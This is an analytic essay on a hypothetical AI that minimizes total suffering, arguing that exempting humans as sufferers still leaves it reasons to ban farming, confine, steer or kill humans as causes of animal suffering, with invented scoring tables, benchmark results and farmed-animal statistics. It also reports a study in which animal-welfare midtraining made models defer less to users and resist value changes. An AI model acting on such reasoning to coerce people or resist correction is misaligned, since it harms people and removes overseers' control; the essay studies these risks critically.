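# Humans as causes of animal suffering under an AI objective that minimizes suffering

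## Suffering-minimizing objectives and the idea of exempting humans

A suffering-minimizing objective ranks outcomes only by how much suffering they contain, with less being better. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s over whether such a goal could be the whole of ethics, mostly because the surest way to end suffering is to leave nobody alive who can suffer. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have raised the same problem for machines. Suppose that a very capable AI had this objective, and that its designers tried to avoid the danger by exempting humans, so that human pain gave the AI no reason to end human lives. Humans would still farm, fish and clear land, causing many animals to suffer. The AI might therefore still have reason to restrict people, coerce them or take decisions out of their hands. The case is hypothetical, as nobody has reported a deployed system with this objective.

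### The objective as a formula

In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, people define an objective and build a machine whose actions are likely to achieve it. The objective may be a cost function, where lower scores are better, or a reward function, where higher scores are better. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use the word "optimizer" only for a system that searches internally through possible plans or outputs for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap is useful for keeping water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer in this sense because the person who designed it did the searching.

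The same paper points out that developers train modern systems rather than writing their goals by hand, so a system may end up with a different objective from the one its training rewarded. For example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door was red might later head for anything red. The hypothetical case avoids this problem by assuming that the AI pursues exactly the objective its designers chose, which gives an exemption for humans its best chance of working.

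The objective itself is a weighted sum over sentient beings, that is, beings able to suffer:

$$a^{*}=\arg\min_{a\in A}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i\in B(a)} w_i\,s_i(a)\right]$$

Here *A* is the set of actions open to the AI, and *a* is any one of them. *B(a)* contains every sentient being that is alive now or will live later if the AI does *a*. *s<sub>i</sub>(a)* is the suffering that being *i* undergoes from now on, with its intensity added up over time, and is never negative. The moral weight *w<sub>i</sub>* multiplies an animal's suffering to make it comparable with a human's, so it is 1 for a human and might be 0.1 for some animal. 𝔼 is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The AI picks *a\**, the action with the smallest expected total.

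The objective has no term for happiness, and a being that never comes to exist adds nothing to total suffering. Lowering the total is always better, however low it already is. A system with this goal and no other value is a pure minimizer.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) makes the general point that a system can choose harmful actions without any hostility to people, because they improve its chances of completing a task. This would apply to an AI that minimizes suffering. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a strict utility function would make an AI less creative and so less intelligent, and that no agent can ever finish a goal like eliminating all possible obstacles. That is a fair reason to doubt that anyone could build a pure minimizer, but it is weaker as reassurance, since a system could do a great deal of harm without removing every obstacle.

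### Negative utilitarianism and the world destruction argument

In ethics, this same ranking is called negative utilitarianism. Knutsson's *The world destruction argument* (2019) defines it as the view that an act is right if and only if it leaves no more total suffering than any alternative open to the agent would. This is the strong version; weaker versions give some weight to happiness but more to suffering. The idea goes back to Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Tabatabaei's *From The Decrease of Suffering to The Destruction of The World* (2026) describes it as partly a response to utopian politics, in which the promise of maximal happiness could be used to excuse authoritarian rule.

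In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) list some of the intuitions behind the view: that help should go first to the worst off, that existing people have a stronger claim than people who don't yet exist, that no amount of joy makes up for torture, and that happiness is only the absence of suffering. A person can hold most of these without believing, as negative utilitarians do, that only suffering counts.

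The world destruction argument targets that step. Ingemar Hedenius made it in Swedish in 1955, against his own theory, and R. N. Smart presented it in English in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958). Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Unless the ruler uses it, people now alive will suffer at least a little before they die, so negative utilitarianism makes using it his duty. Smart concluded that the theory is wrong, because using the weapon would plainly be wicked.

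The formula gives the same result without the ruler. No *s<sub>i</sub>* can fall below zero, so the total cannot either. An action that instantly and painlessly ends all sentient life brings the total to exactly zero, while a future with a single headache scores worse, however happy it is otherwise. Smart's weapon killed only humans, though he remarked in passing that its user would be the saviour "of the animals too". That is not strictly true. Knutsson points out that human extinction alone would leave room for more suffering wild animals and remove the humans who might one day have helped them, so the argument holds strictly only if all sentient life ends.

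Tabatabaei collects the replies that defenders have tried. Harry Acton and John Watkins said that Popper wanted to reduce avoidable suffering, and that reducing is not eliminating. J. J. C. Smart, R. N. Smart's brother, answered that this was like saying zero is not a number. He is right about an optimizer, since the minimum is zero if zero suffering is achievable. David Pearce objected that nobody could plan the extinction of all life without causing great distress, and Watkins that suffering creatures might evolve again. These objections about feasibility have some force against a human conspirator and much less against a machine far more capable than people, and they don't change how the objective ranks the outcomes. Even if suffering creatures evolved again, a few million years without suffering would count as an improvement. As for the distress, R. N. Smart had already observed that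 a lifetime of toothache and illness usually outweighs the brief misery of a stabbing.

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, examines a softer view, on which only suffering of some extreme depth cannot be compensated for. He still considers its apparent support for extinction its greatest drawback. A defender of the view can reply that it only ranks outcomes and leaves open what anyone ought to do about them. This reply doesn't help the designer of an AI, because an optimizer acts on its ranking.

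Knutsson argues that counting happiness as well as suffering would not help. Traditional utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, faces a replacement objection that Dale Jamieson described in 1984. A traditional utilitarian cannot object to painlessly killing everyone if equally happy people take their place. If the replacements would be slightly happier, the killing becomes right, even in a paradise where nobody suffers. Only the traditional theory recommends the killing when the replacements would suffer more than present people but have enough extra happiness to outweigh it. Knutsson concludes that world destruction is no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism, though this does not clear negative utilitarianism of the objection. The replacement objection also applies to AI. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs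 general intelligence distinction* (2021) discusses a superintelligence that turns as much matter as it can into "hedonium", the arrangement that yields the most pleasure per kilogram and second. This would kill everyone, because human brains are a poor arrangement by that standard.

### Three ways to exempt humans

Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, applied the negative version to AI. He imagined a superintelligence that fully respects human values, infers from them that minimizing suffering ranks above maximizing joy, and concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on the planet. He said explicitly that this was a tool for thinking, not a prediction, though he found it easy to predict that humanity would declare war on such a machine. Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, asked whether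 people setting up such an AI would leave that outcome open or veto it in advance.

Exempting humans builds the veto into the AI's objective. The designer has reason to do this because neither she nor the people whose consent she needs want to die. She may also agree with Gloor that an AI project should aim at goals with the broadest possible support, which most probably rules out ending the species. But she still cares about suffering, so she amends the objective rather than abandoning it. Animal suffering still counts, and the AI would have plenty of it to reduce. Metzinger remarks that wild animals would go on suffering even if every human became a vegan Buddha.

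A designer does better to change the AI's objective, or the list of actions open to it, than to tamper with its beliefs. *Absolutist AI* (2023) considers a system built to be nearly certain that some group of humans is more valuable than any number of happier artificial beings. A capable system would draw conclusions from that belief. It might infer that human DNA must be what matters, and then replace people with a large number of creatures that carry human DNA and feel nothing. An exemption of humans as sufferers is any change that stops human suffering from being a reason to end or remake human lives. It could take three forms.

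The bluntest exemption gives human suffering zero weight, by setting *w<sub>i</sub>* to 0 for every human. Killing a person would then no longer improve the score by ending that person's pain, but relieving the pain would not improve it either, and causing more would not worsen it. Breaking a man's arm would improve the score if it spared one hen a minute of distress. Few designers concerned about suffering would accept this.

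A gentler form counts only the suffering that the AI adds to humans. For each human, the designer replaces *s<sub>i</sub>(a)* with

$$\max\bigl(0,\;s_i(a)-s_i^{0}\bigr)$$

where *s<sub>i</sub><sup>0</sup>* is what the person would have suffered on some baseline, for instance if the AI had done nothing. Breaking the arm now counts against the AI, while existing backaches and griefs drop out. The "max" matters. Without it, the designer would only be subtracting a fixed amount from the total, every action would keep its old rank, and killing a person in pain would earn credit again. People not yet born make further trouble. Almost anything a powerful AI does will change who meets whom and so who is born, and somebody who would not have existed on the baseline has a baseline of zero. All of that person's suffering then counts as added, and the AI regains a reason to prevent births. The designer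 can avoid this by comparing whole populations, or by applying the rule only to people alive today, but she has to notice the problem first.

The remaining form leaves the sum unchanged and forbids the AI to kill humans by removing every action that would do so from the set *A*. This is close to what *Absolutist AI* recommends. A system under an absolute prohibition might still rank a world without humans above a world with them, but it would not act on that ranking. Tabatabaei reaches a similar position from moral theory, proposing a right to life as one of the safeguards that negative utilitarianism needs. His evidence that reduction turns into elimination comes from suicide, family killings and the mass deaths at Jonestown, so we can learn little from it about machines, but the safeguard does not depend on that evidence.

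*Absolutist AI* concedes that a ban on killing prevents only the acts it covers. The AI's objective still counts human suffering, and the AI could reduce that suffering without killing anyone. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) repeats Roman Yampolskiy's example of an AI that is told to make everyone happy and forcibly lobotomizes every man, woman and child. An AI could also arrange for people to stop having children, the goal of the anti-natalists in Metzinger's essay. On its own, then, the ban stops the AI from killing people directly to end their suffering, but not from altering their lives for the same reason. Designers could combine the ban with either of the other two forms.

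### Sufferers and causes

All three forms treat humans as moral patients, beings whose suffering or welfare counts morally in its own right. A moral agent is a being that can choose its actions and be held responsible for them. A hen is only a patient, since she can suffer but nobody blames her for pecking another hen. Most adult humans are both patients and agents.

A farmer who keeps 1,000 hens in cages may have a bad back and lie awake in years when feed is expensive, so his own suffering counts in the total the AI minimizes. He also decides how the hens live, and caged hens are estimated to fare badly. Knutsson reports lifetime welfare scores for American farm animals, on a scale from −10 to 10, by the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood and the animal welfare expert Sara Shields. Norwood gave caged laying hens −8 and Shields gave them −7. These scores are judgment calls, and the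 two differed widely on chickens raised for meat (3 against −8), but they nearly agreed on caged hens.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose the farmer suffers 50 units a year, each of his 1,000 hens suffers 20, and a hen's moral weight is 0.05. The hens contribute 1,000 × 20 × 0.05 = 1,000 units and the farmer contributes 50. Giving his suffering zero weight removes his 50 units. Counting only the suffering the AI adds also removes them, provided the AI does not make his back worse. A ban on killing keeps the 50 units but rules out killing him as a way to reduce suffering. Under all three versions the hens' 1,000 units remain, and their size depends on whether he keeps the cages, opens the barn doors or gives up hens. To stop the AI from restricting or steering that decision, the designer would need to make a separate change that exempts humans as agents.

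## Why exempting humans as sufferers does not exempt them as causes

What holds for the farmer and his hens holds for anyone whose meals, work or use of land affects animals. The general argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The objective counts an animal's suffering whatever caused it.
2. Humans cause a large amount of animal suffering.
3. Some limits on what humans do would reduce that suffering.
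4. Exempting humans as sufferers changes how the AI counts human suffering, or forbids the AI to kill, but leaves the links between human choices and animal suffering as they were.
5. Therefore the AI still has a reason to limit what humans do.

The AI has a reason to limit people if at least one plan that limits them scores better than leaving them alone. In that case, a pure minimizer will not leave them alone, because it picks whichever plan scores best. But the best plan may not limit people at all. A cheap egg substitute, for instance, might score better than a ban on cages.

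### Objections to the premises

The formula for total suffering does not account for causes. A hen's broken bone adds the same amount whether she broke it in a cage or in a fox's jaws. A designer could write a different formula that leaves out any suffering that comes about through a human decision, but this would exempt humans as agents and seriously undermine her purpose. She built the AI because she cared about suffering, yet it would work to reduce the suffering caused by foxes and ignore the suffering caused by cages.

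Animals might also matter much less than the argument assumes. *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?*, an essay from the animal advocacy organisation Anima International, reports one researcher's estimate that a human's capacity for welfare is between one and about 100,000 times a chicken's, after allowing for the chance that chickens feel nothing. If a farmer has 1,000 hens and each suffers 20 units a year, the flock's suffering would then count as between 0.2 and 20,000 units. Even 0.2 units would give the AI something to reduce, but almost any suffering it caused the farmer would outweigh that, if the AI counts his suffering at all.

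People who study wild animals question whether humans increase animal suffering on balance. Clearing a forest kills the animals in it, but it also prevents the births of many others that would have starved or been eaten, so the net effect could go either way. The argument holds in both cases, because the AI can treat each practice separately. It could stop people from caging animals and let them continue clearing forests, or it might even promote clearing. *The real AI nightmare* (2024), an opinion essay in the Los Angeles Times, favours AI that acts in the interest of all sentient beings, and accepts that such AI might eliminate zoos, ban animal testing or destroy "nonessential ecosystems" to reduce wild animal suffering. Many people would object to losing the ecosystems at least as strongly as to losing the zoos. So where human activity reduces animal suffering, the AI still has a reason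 to interfere, by pushing people into doing more of it.

A more hopeful objection to the claim that limits would help is that most people who eat meat want the taste and the price, and a capable AI could supply both without an animal. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* rates the risk of factory farming persisting into the far future as very low because producers will probably be able to grow delicious meat without any sentient being. An essay from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy also describes a large opportunity here. Animals' bodies limit how much more efficient AI can make a factory farm, but AI could be far more creative if it started from cells.

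A good reply, from the same Open Philanthropy essay, is that humanity already has the wealth to end factory farming many times over and chooses not to. Some people would still want meat from animals. Others would take decades to switch, and a ban in the meantime would spare animals that a gradual change in the market would not. Better meat substitutes would also do little for animals in zoos or laboratories. Substitutes could greatly weaken the AI's reason to limit people, but to remove that reason they would have to replace every harmful practice quickly.

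Even if the exemption leaves the causal links unchanged, it may protect human choices indirectly, because people suffer when others restrict them. If the AI counts the suffering it adds to humans, then lost income, frustration and fear of the police all count against a ban, and this can change which plan the AI chooses. But the objective would still favor coercion that prevented enough animal suffering to outweigh the human suffering it added. The protection also depends entirely on how bad people feel. If an AI steered people without their noticing, or gave them pleasant lives and no say in anything, little or no human suffering would count against its plan.

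### Four options with invented scores

An example shows how much the result depends on how the designer counts human suffering. The AI has four options, each leading to some amount of animal and human suffering. The numbers are invented and cover only the animals that human activity affects. Killing everyone scores zero because no humans are left to suffer or to farm animals. The last three columns give the total that the AI minimizes if it weights human and animal suffering equally, if it gives human suffering zero weight, and if it counts only the human suffering it adds.

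| Option | Animal suffering | Human suffering | Equal weight | Zero weight for humans | Only added human suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave humans alone | 100 | 10 | 110 | 100 | 100 |
| Ban farming | 20 | 12 | 32 | 20 | 22 |
| Confine humans | 5 | 30 | 35 | 5 | 25 |
| Kill humans painlessly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights on human and animal suffering, killing leaves the least total suffering, as one would expect from the world destruction argument. If the designer forbids killing, the ban on farming has the lowest total at 32 units, followed by confinement at 35. Compared with the ban, confinement would prevent another 15 units of animal suffering but add 18 units of human suffering.

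Now suppose that the designer gives human suffering zero weight, hoping that the AI will then leave people alone. Killing humans still ranks first because it ends the 100 units of suffering that they cause, even though the 10 units that they suffer no longer count. She therefore also needs the rule against killing. Once she adds it, confinement wins, leaving 5 units of suffering that the AI counts, against 20 for the ban on farming. Confinement's only disadvantage was how much people would suffer in it, so ignoring human suffering makes the AI treat people worse.

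She doesn't have to set the weight on human suffering to zero for the AI to choose confinement. If the weight is *h*, the ban scores 20 + 12*h* and confinement scores 5 + 30*h*. These are equal when *h* is 15/18, or about 0.83, so discounting human suffering by a little over a sixth is enough to turn the ban into confinement. Leaving humans alone beats the ban only when 100 + 10*h* is less than 20 + 12*h*, which requires *h* to be above 40. An AI with that weighting would leave the farms alone, but it would also have a much stronger reason to manage people's lives for their own good. Other invented numbers would move these thresholds, but giving human suffering less weight would still reduce the penalty for harsh measures.

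Counting only added suffering works better than giving human suffering zero weight. People suffer 10 units in the baseline, where the AI leaves everyone alone. The ban adds 2 and scores 22, while confinement adds 20 and scores 25, so the AI again chooses the ban if the designer forbids killing. Otherwise it chooses killing, as before, because a painless death adds no suffering for the person who dies. On these numbers, this exemption protects people from confinement but not from the ban.

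Even that protection is fragile, because the rule applies to each person separately and ignores any relief. Suppose the ban makes slaughterhouse workers better off by 4 units and other people worse off by 6. Total human suffering still rises from 10 to 12, but the AI counts the full 6. The ban now scores 26 and loses to confinement at 25, provided confinement makes nobody better off. An AI with this rule can therefore reject a plan because it helps some people and hurts others, and choose one that hurts everybody more.

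A fifth option, in which the AI supplies excellent animal-free meat, can test the hope about substitutes. It has 15 units of animal suffering and 10 of human suffering. It beats both the ban and confinement with equal weights, scoring 25, and when the AI counts only added suffering, scoring 15. With human suffering at zero weight, it loses to confinement, 15 against 5. Where it wins, the AI could do better still by closing the remaining farms once the meat is available. If that left, say, 6 units of animal suffering and 11 of human suffering, it would score 17 with equal weights and 7 with only added suffering. Good substitutes would mean far less coercion in this example, since most people would have given up farmed meat before any ban, but the remaining farmers would still face one.

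### Sufferers, causes and competitors

A man with toothache adds to total suffering through his own pain, and he also causes suffering when he buys eggs from caged hens. He might be a competitor too, if he uses land, energy or materials that would improve the AI's score more somewhere else. Even a contented vegan could be a competitor in this sense. Exempting humans as sufferers covers only the man's toothache, so he still counts as a cause and possibly as a competitor.

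A thought experiment from online discussions of AI alignment shows how competition for resources could lead an AI to eliminate humans. There are about 20 quadrillion ants on Earth, or 2.5 million for every human. Suppose that people build a superintelligence to maximize the total utility of all sentient beings, and give each ant the same moral weight as a human. Human welfare is then a negligible share of the total. An ant also needs only about a ten-millionth of the resources that a human does, so the resources that keep one person comfortable could support millions of ants equally well. The AI gets the most utility by humanely reducing the human population to zero and spending the resources on more ants. If its designers forbid extinction, it might keep around a hundred humans as a breeding population. The ants would also be at risk of replacement, since smaller animals need even fewer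 resources.

Giving ants a lower weight helps only if it is far lower. Suppose moral weight were proportional to the logarithm of the number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A human has about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses and an ant about 10<sup>8</sup>, so a human would get a weight of 14 and an ant a weight of 8. Ants would still outweigh humans in total by more than a million to one. Making weight proportional to the resources each animal needs does remove the AI's incentive to replace humans. A society that spent $1 million a year on each person would then spend 10 cents on each ant, or roughly $8 quadrillion on all humans and $2 quadrillion on all ants. Nothing known about what ants feel supports this ratio, and a designer would choose it because the alternatives are intolerable.

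AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) makes a similar argument about conscious machines. If AI systems could get more pleasure than humans from the same energy, an ethic of maximizing total wellbeing would favour giving them the energy. The essay quotes the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom on "super-beneficiaries" and describes a compromise in their work that leaves humans with 0.01% of resources. It treats even this compromise as a sign of utilitarian priorities. That seems harsh on a proposal meant to guarantee humans a share, though the worry about the underlying ethic is fair.

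Both arguments concern an AI that maximizes total utility, and neither applies directly to one that minimizes suffering. A minimizer has no reason to create more ants or blissful machines, because a being that never exists adds no suffering, and it would prefer fewer ants. Humans would compete with it only for the resources it needs for its work, such as energy for its computers or land for its equipment.

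There are about 2.5 million ants for every human. If a minimizer counts each ant as much as a human, then sparing every ant one second of pain is worth inflicting 2.5 million seconds (about 29 days) of equally bad pain on every human. If ants can suffer at all, ploughing, building and spraying insecticide presumably hurt many of them. An exemption that only counted the suffering added to humans would then protect people from almost nothing.

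The same thought experiment also covers predators, which, as humans would, cause suffering through what they do. Predators and their prey are usually of roughly similar size, so they get roughly similar weights, and being eaten is very bad for the prey. The AI could let predators die out, apart from about a hundred of each species, or feed them vegetable protein or meat grown in vats. Feeding would be enough for a lion, which hunts when it is hungry, but not for a housecat, which hunts even when it is well fed. So small robots would have to follow carnivores around, including many beetle larvae, and prevent kills. With no deaths from hunger, disease or predators, the prey would multiply until they starved, so the AI would need to manage births as well.

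Just removing the predators would create other problems. After people eliminated wolves from most of Europe and North America, deer multiplied and altered whole forests. In the sea, almost every animal visible to the naked eye eats other animals. A maximizer whose objective includes the welfare of all these animals therefore has reason to keep a huge, closely supervised zoo.

Under this scheme, the cat isn't blamed and its welfare counts in full, but it still gets a new diet and a robot guard because of what it does to mice. A person who eats chicken is in much the same position. A pure minimizer would have less reason to keep cats at all, since letting the species die out painlessly would end the suffering of cats and also spare the mice. A rule against killing humans would stop the AI from killing people who eat chicken, but it would still allow the AI to change their diet and assign them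 guards.

### Systems with several values

This argument assumes an AI whose only goal is to minimize suffering, but people who want AI to care about animals usually propose something else. *Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes that AI systems weigh human prosperity against the flourishing of other animals. Tse, Moret and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment*, argue for a basic level of concern, enough to prevent harm to animals when that doesn't involve significant costs. An article in Nautilus says that a domestic robot need not always cook vegan meals for a family that isn't vegan, because that would interfere with the family's autonomy. Official guidance only mentions the issue. According to *AI Ethics Guidelines*, the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI (2025) lists risks to "non-human welfare" among those companies should look for.

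An AI with several values could care about hens and still leave farmers alone. Whether it does depends on how the values combine. Suppose the designer simply adds a term for lost freedom to the sum, and a ban on farming takes away *F* units of freedom. With equal weights, the ban scores 32 + *F* and leaving humans alone scores 110, so the AI chooses the ban unless *F* is above 78. Doubling the number of farm animals would double the animal suffering in both options and raise that threshold to 158. The threshold keeps rising as animals are added, so when the values are simply summed, enough animals can outweigh any fixed loss of freedom.

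Under the condition about significant costs, by contrast, the AI helps animals only where the burden on people is small, so helping a trillion hens justifies no more inconvenience than helping a thousand. The AI still has a reason to limit human action, but only in ways that people would hardly mind. This seems to me the best way to answer the argument within ordinary values and without an absolute rule. But the condition's supporters may not want to keep it. In a 2026 reply to critics, listed on PhilPeople, Tse, Ziesche, Singer and their co-author say that "basic" reflected pragmatic constraints rather than principled limits, and that the right degree of concern varies with the application.

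It is also unclear whether developers could set such weights or conditions precisely. Anima International points out that training might teach a language model to repeat that it is 98% sure animals are sentient, without making it act accordingly. The organisation suggests that such models may have habits that depend heavily on context rather than general moral values.

Two benchmarks from 2026 fit that description. In the first, *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), nine language models drove tractors in a simulated harvest. When an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it without penalty or swerve around it, which usually used 2 of about 200 units of fuel. One briefing told the models that their score included their morality, without defining it, and another left morality out. With morality in the briefing, five of the six reasoning models drove over fewer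 than 6% of the animals they met. Without it, all six drove over more than 84%. They understood the controls, since they almost never hit the rocks that damaged the tractor. Adding four lines about driving mechanics to the moral briefing raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 4% to 39%. The models may also have spared animals to raise their score, so even the low rates are weak evidence of concern.

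*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on booking outings for enthusiastic tourists. The best model avoided animal exploitation 64.7% of the time and the worst 19%, compared with 65% for choosing at random. The harmful outing was deliberately the closest match to each request, so the low scores partly reflect models giving customers what they asked for. When the instructions described a travel company that favours what is good for animals, scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. Of the four models that took both this test and the tractor test, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on this one and lowest on the other.

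*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that language models have no drives of their own and take their goals from users' prompts, so fears that they will seek power in pursuit of a fixed goal don't apply to them. The tractor results are consistent with the claim about prompts. But if goals come from prompts, an operator could give a model the goal of minimizing suffering. The model might not pursue that goal single-mindedly, since a model that changes course over four lines about driving doesn't look much like a pure minimizer.

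### Training language models on compassion for animals

Developers could try to build concern for animals into a model instead of relying on the prompt. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They used midtraining, an extra stage between a model's first training on vast amounts of text and its later training on example conversations. Another language model wrote a few thousand documents for this stage, such as policy memos, research abstracts and news articles. These presented concern for animal welfare as something that competent institutions have and that produces good results, but were not supposed to tell anyone to care about animals. Many cited invented research in which helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. For comparison, the researchers trained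 a second copy of the model on a similar number of questions about animals with compassionate answers.

To measure the effect, they built a benchmark of 26 questions called Animal Norms In Moral Assessment (ANIMA). In one, a user asks for good strategies to relocate a colony of foxes from a city park. In another, a marine biologist has discovered an unknown (and fictional) creature near deep-sea vents and wonders whether to bring dozens back to the laboratory. A language model marks each answer as a pass or a fail on whichever of 13 dimensions apply, such as whether the answer considers the animals' interests, gives priority to severe harms and admits uncertainty. The score is the average across those dimensions. A model that refuses to discuss the subject scores poorly, and control questions are used to test whether it wrongly extends its concern to things that aren't plausibly sentient.

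The model trained on documents scored 76.8%, against 40.4% for the one trained on questions and answers. Both then went through ordinary instruction training unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%, and after 5,000 they were 52.2% and 51.7%, with no significant difference between them. The document-trained model had lost much of its gain, while the other had improved. This may be partly because ANIMA scores also depend on skill at answering questions. The version of Llama in this comparison had already learned that skill. In another experiment, the researchers used the base version, which had not learned it, and ordinary instruction training alone raised its score from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%.

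That comparison does not show that the concern for animals had washed out completely, because both models had received some training on animals. In a separate test, the control model was trained on documents about urban density instead. After 5,000 unrelated examples, the model trained on animal documents still led by 55.7% to 44.8%. It also showed more compassion towards humans, although its documents were not about them.

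The advantage of documents over questions and answers is harder to interpret because the document-trained model learned from about 27 times as much relevant text, 5.12 million tokens (words or pieces of words) compared with 0.19 million. All the results come from one small model, and the researchers had not yet checked the marking model's judgments against human experts' judgments.

The study is more fundamentally limited as evidence about objectives because ANIMA grades what a model writes when someone asks it a question. Both a model with a mild preference for sparing animals and a pure minimizer able to write a thoughtful answer could score well. Brazilek and Tidmarsh show that training on a few thousand documents can change how a small model discusses animals, at least for a while. They did not test whether the model ranks outcomes by suffering or searches for plans that reduce it, and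 nothing in their results suggests that such training would produce a suffering-minimizing objective.

One result bears on whether concern for animals might make a system resist people. On a small set of questions written by the researchers, the models trained on animal documents deferred less to human users and were more reluctant to accept changes to their values. Brazilek and Tidmarsh say this suggests that the models had become less corrigible, or less willing to let people correct them. But on an existing corrigibility benchmark from the AI company Anthropic, the trained model scored 0.367, effectively the same as the original model's 0.365. The existing benchmark is probably the better guide because the other result rests on so few questions, but both tests measure how a model answers questions about correction, not what it does when somebody tries to correct it.

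## How much animal suffering human food production causes

One premise of the argument is that humans cause a large amount of animal suffering. Counting the animals affected can partly test this premise. Food is the natural place to start because the numbers are enormous and governments keep statistics on farming and fishing. But a count of deaths doesn't measure suffering, so an AI that minimizes suffering would also need to know how long the animals suffer, how badly, and how much their suffering matters compared with a human's.

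### How many animals people kill for food

Governments count slaughtered land animals individually. According to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), people slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, 1.85% more than in 2023. That increase was about twice the growth rate of the human population. Most of the animals were chickens. Ducks came second at 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cows combined. The true total is higher because some countries don't report every species and because, according to Our World in Data (2024), the figures exclude the male chicks that the egg industry kills.

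Fish statistics are in tonnes, so researchers estimate the number of fish by dividing the tonnage of each species by the weight of a typical fish. Mood and Brooke (2024), in *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually*, collected those weights largely through internet searches and estimated that people caught an average of 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild finfish a year in 2000–2019. The estimate for 2019 alone was lower, at 980 billion to 1.9 trillion, mainly because boats landed fewer anchoveta, a small Peruvian fish that makes up 28% of the average catch by number. In 2010, more than half of the fish went into fishmeal and oil. The estimates exclude illegal catches, fish that crews throw back and fish that die in lost gear.

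*Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) used the same approach for farmed finfish and estimated that 124 billion were killed in 2019 (range 78 to 171 billion), nine times the number in 1990. Fishcount, the project behind both studies, has since estimated 133 billion for 2022 (86 to 181 billion), along with 630 billion farmed crustaceans (310 to 950 billion), of which 230 to 780 billion were shrimps and prawns. Fishing boats catch about 25 trillion wild shrimps a year, according to Faunalytics' *How Many Shrimps Are Killed For Food?*, though at least 70% of those belong to one tiny species that people make into shrimp paste.

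Estimates for insects are the least certain. *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033* (McKay and Shah, 2025), a report for the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimates a recent toll of 472 billion insects a year, with a 90% range of 51 billion to 2.6 trillion. This covers only mealworms and black soldier fly larvae. The report forecasts 4.9 trillion a year by 2033 (1.8 to 17.3 trillion) if insect farms can make money, but notes that recent events at two insect companies would lower the forecast slightly.

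They also expect chicken slaughter to rise by about 15% by 2033, but it may not keep rising after that. A commenter on their report quotes a 2022 forecast from the prediction site Metaculus of 82 billion chickens slaughtered in 2032, 64 billion in 2052 and 9 billion in 2122. Forecasters predicted this decline mainly because they expected meat grown without animals to replace farmed meat.

Growing plants kills animals too. Faunalytics' *If You Eat, You Harm Animals* mentions field mice run over by tractors, birds' nests caught in combine harvesters, fish in polluted runoff and countless insects. Critics of vegetarian diets often cite an estimate of 7.3 billion field animals killed a year in the United States. Anthropocene Magazine (2018) reports that Bob Fischer and Andy Lamey, two philosophers who reviewed the evidence, call this figure "clearly too high". It generalizes from two weak studies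 to crops and regions where death rates may be quite different. Another study, described by Sentient Media, found that the mice missing from a field after harvest had mostly moved to its edges.

Fischer and Lamey also ask whether the deaths should count against farming if the mice existed only because the field fed them, or if a predator killed them after the harvest removed their cover. An AI that counts suffering regardless of who or what caused it would instead need to know how the mice would have fared without the field, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

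### Animals killed and animals alive

For most kinds of suffering on farms, the number of animals alive at one time matters more than the number killed. Multiplying the number alive by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the total hours farmed animals live each year. The number killed matters for suffering at slaughter, which is usually short. The table uses recent estimates that McKay and Shah compiled, with 90% ranges in brackets, and assumes a human population of 8 billion.

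| Farmed animals | Killed per year (billions) | Alive at one time (billions) | Hours lived per year, for each human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens raised for meat | 76 | 10 | 11,000 |
| Finfish | 134 (86–181) | 223 (180–265) | 244,000 |
| Shrimps | 440 (300–620) | 230 (150–370) | 252,000 |
| Insects | 472 (51–2,600) | 38 (4–255) | 42,000 |

Farmers kill more than three times as many insects as finfish, but almost six times as many finfish are alive at any moment, because farmed fish often live for more than a year and insect larvae live for a few weeks.

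The table's number of living meat chickens is uncertain, though it is given without a range. McKay and Shah calculated it from the age at which American producers slaughter their birds, about seven weeks. The FAO estimates that 27.2 billion chickens were alive in 2023. Another commenter on the report, Vasco Grilo, estimates that 5.4 billion of these are laying hens, which would leave more than 21 billion meat chickens, double the number in the table. The difference may be because birds in other countries grow more slowly.

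The estimate for wild-caught fish covers only their capture and death, because people don't cause the rest of their lives. Most fishing crews don't stun their catch, so death is rarely quick. If each fish took an hour to die, a figure chosen only for illustration, the 1.1 to 2.2 trillion fish caught each year would suffer for a total of roughly 140 to 275 hours per human. That is far less than the time farmed fish spend on farms, even though fishing kills about ten times as many. The AI would also have to subtract the suffering the fish would have felt in dying some other way.

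### Duration and intensity

Mood and colleagues describe the scale of an animal welfare problem as severity times duration times the number of animals. Adding moral weight gives

$$\text{suffering}=w\times N\times t\times k$$

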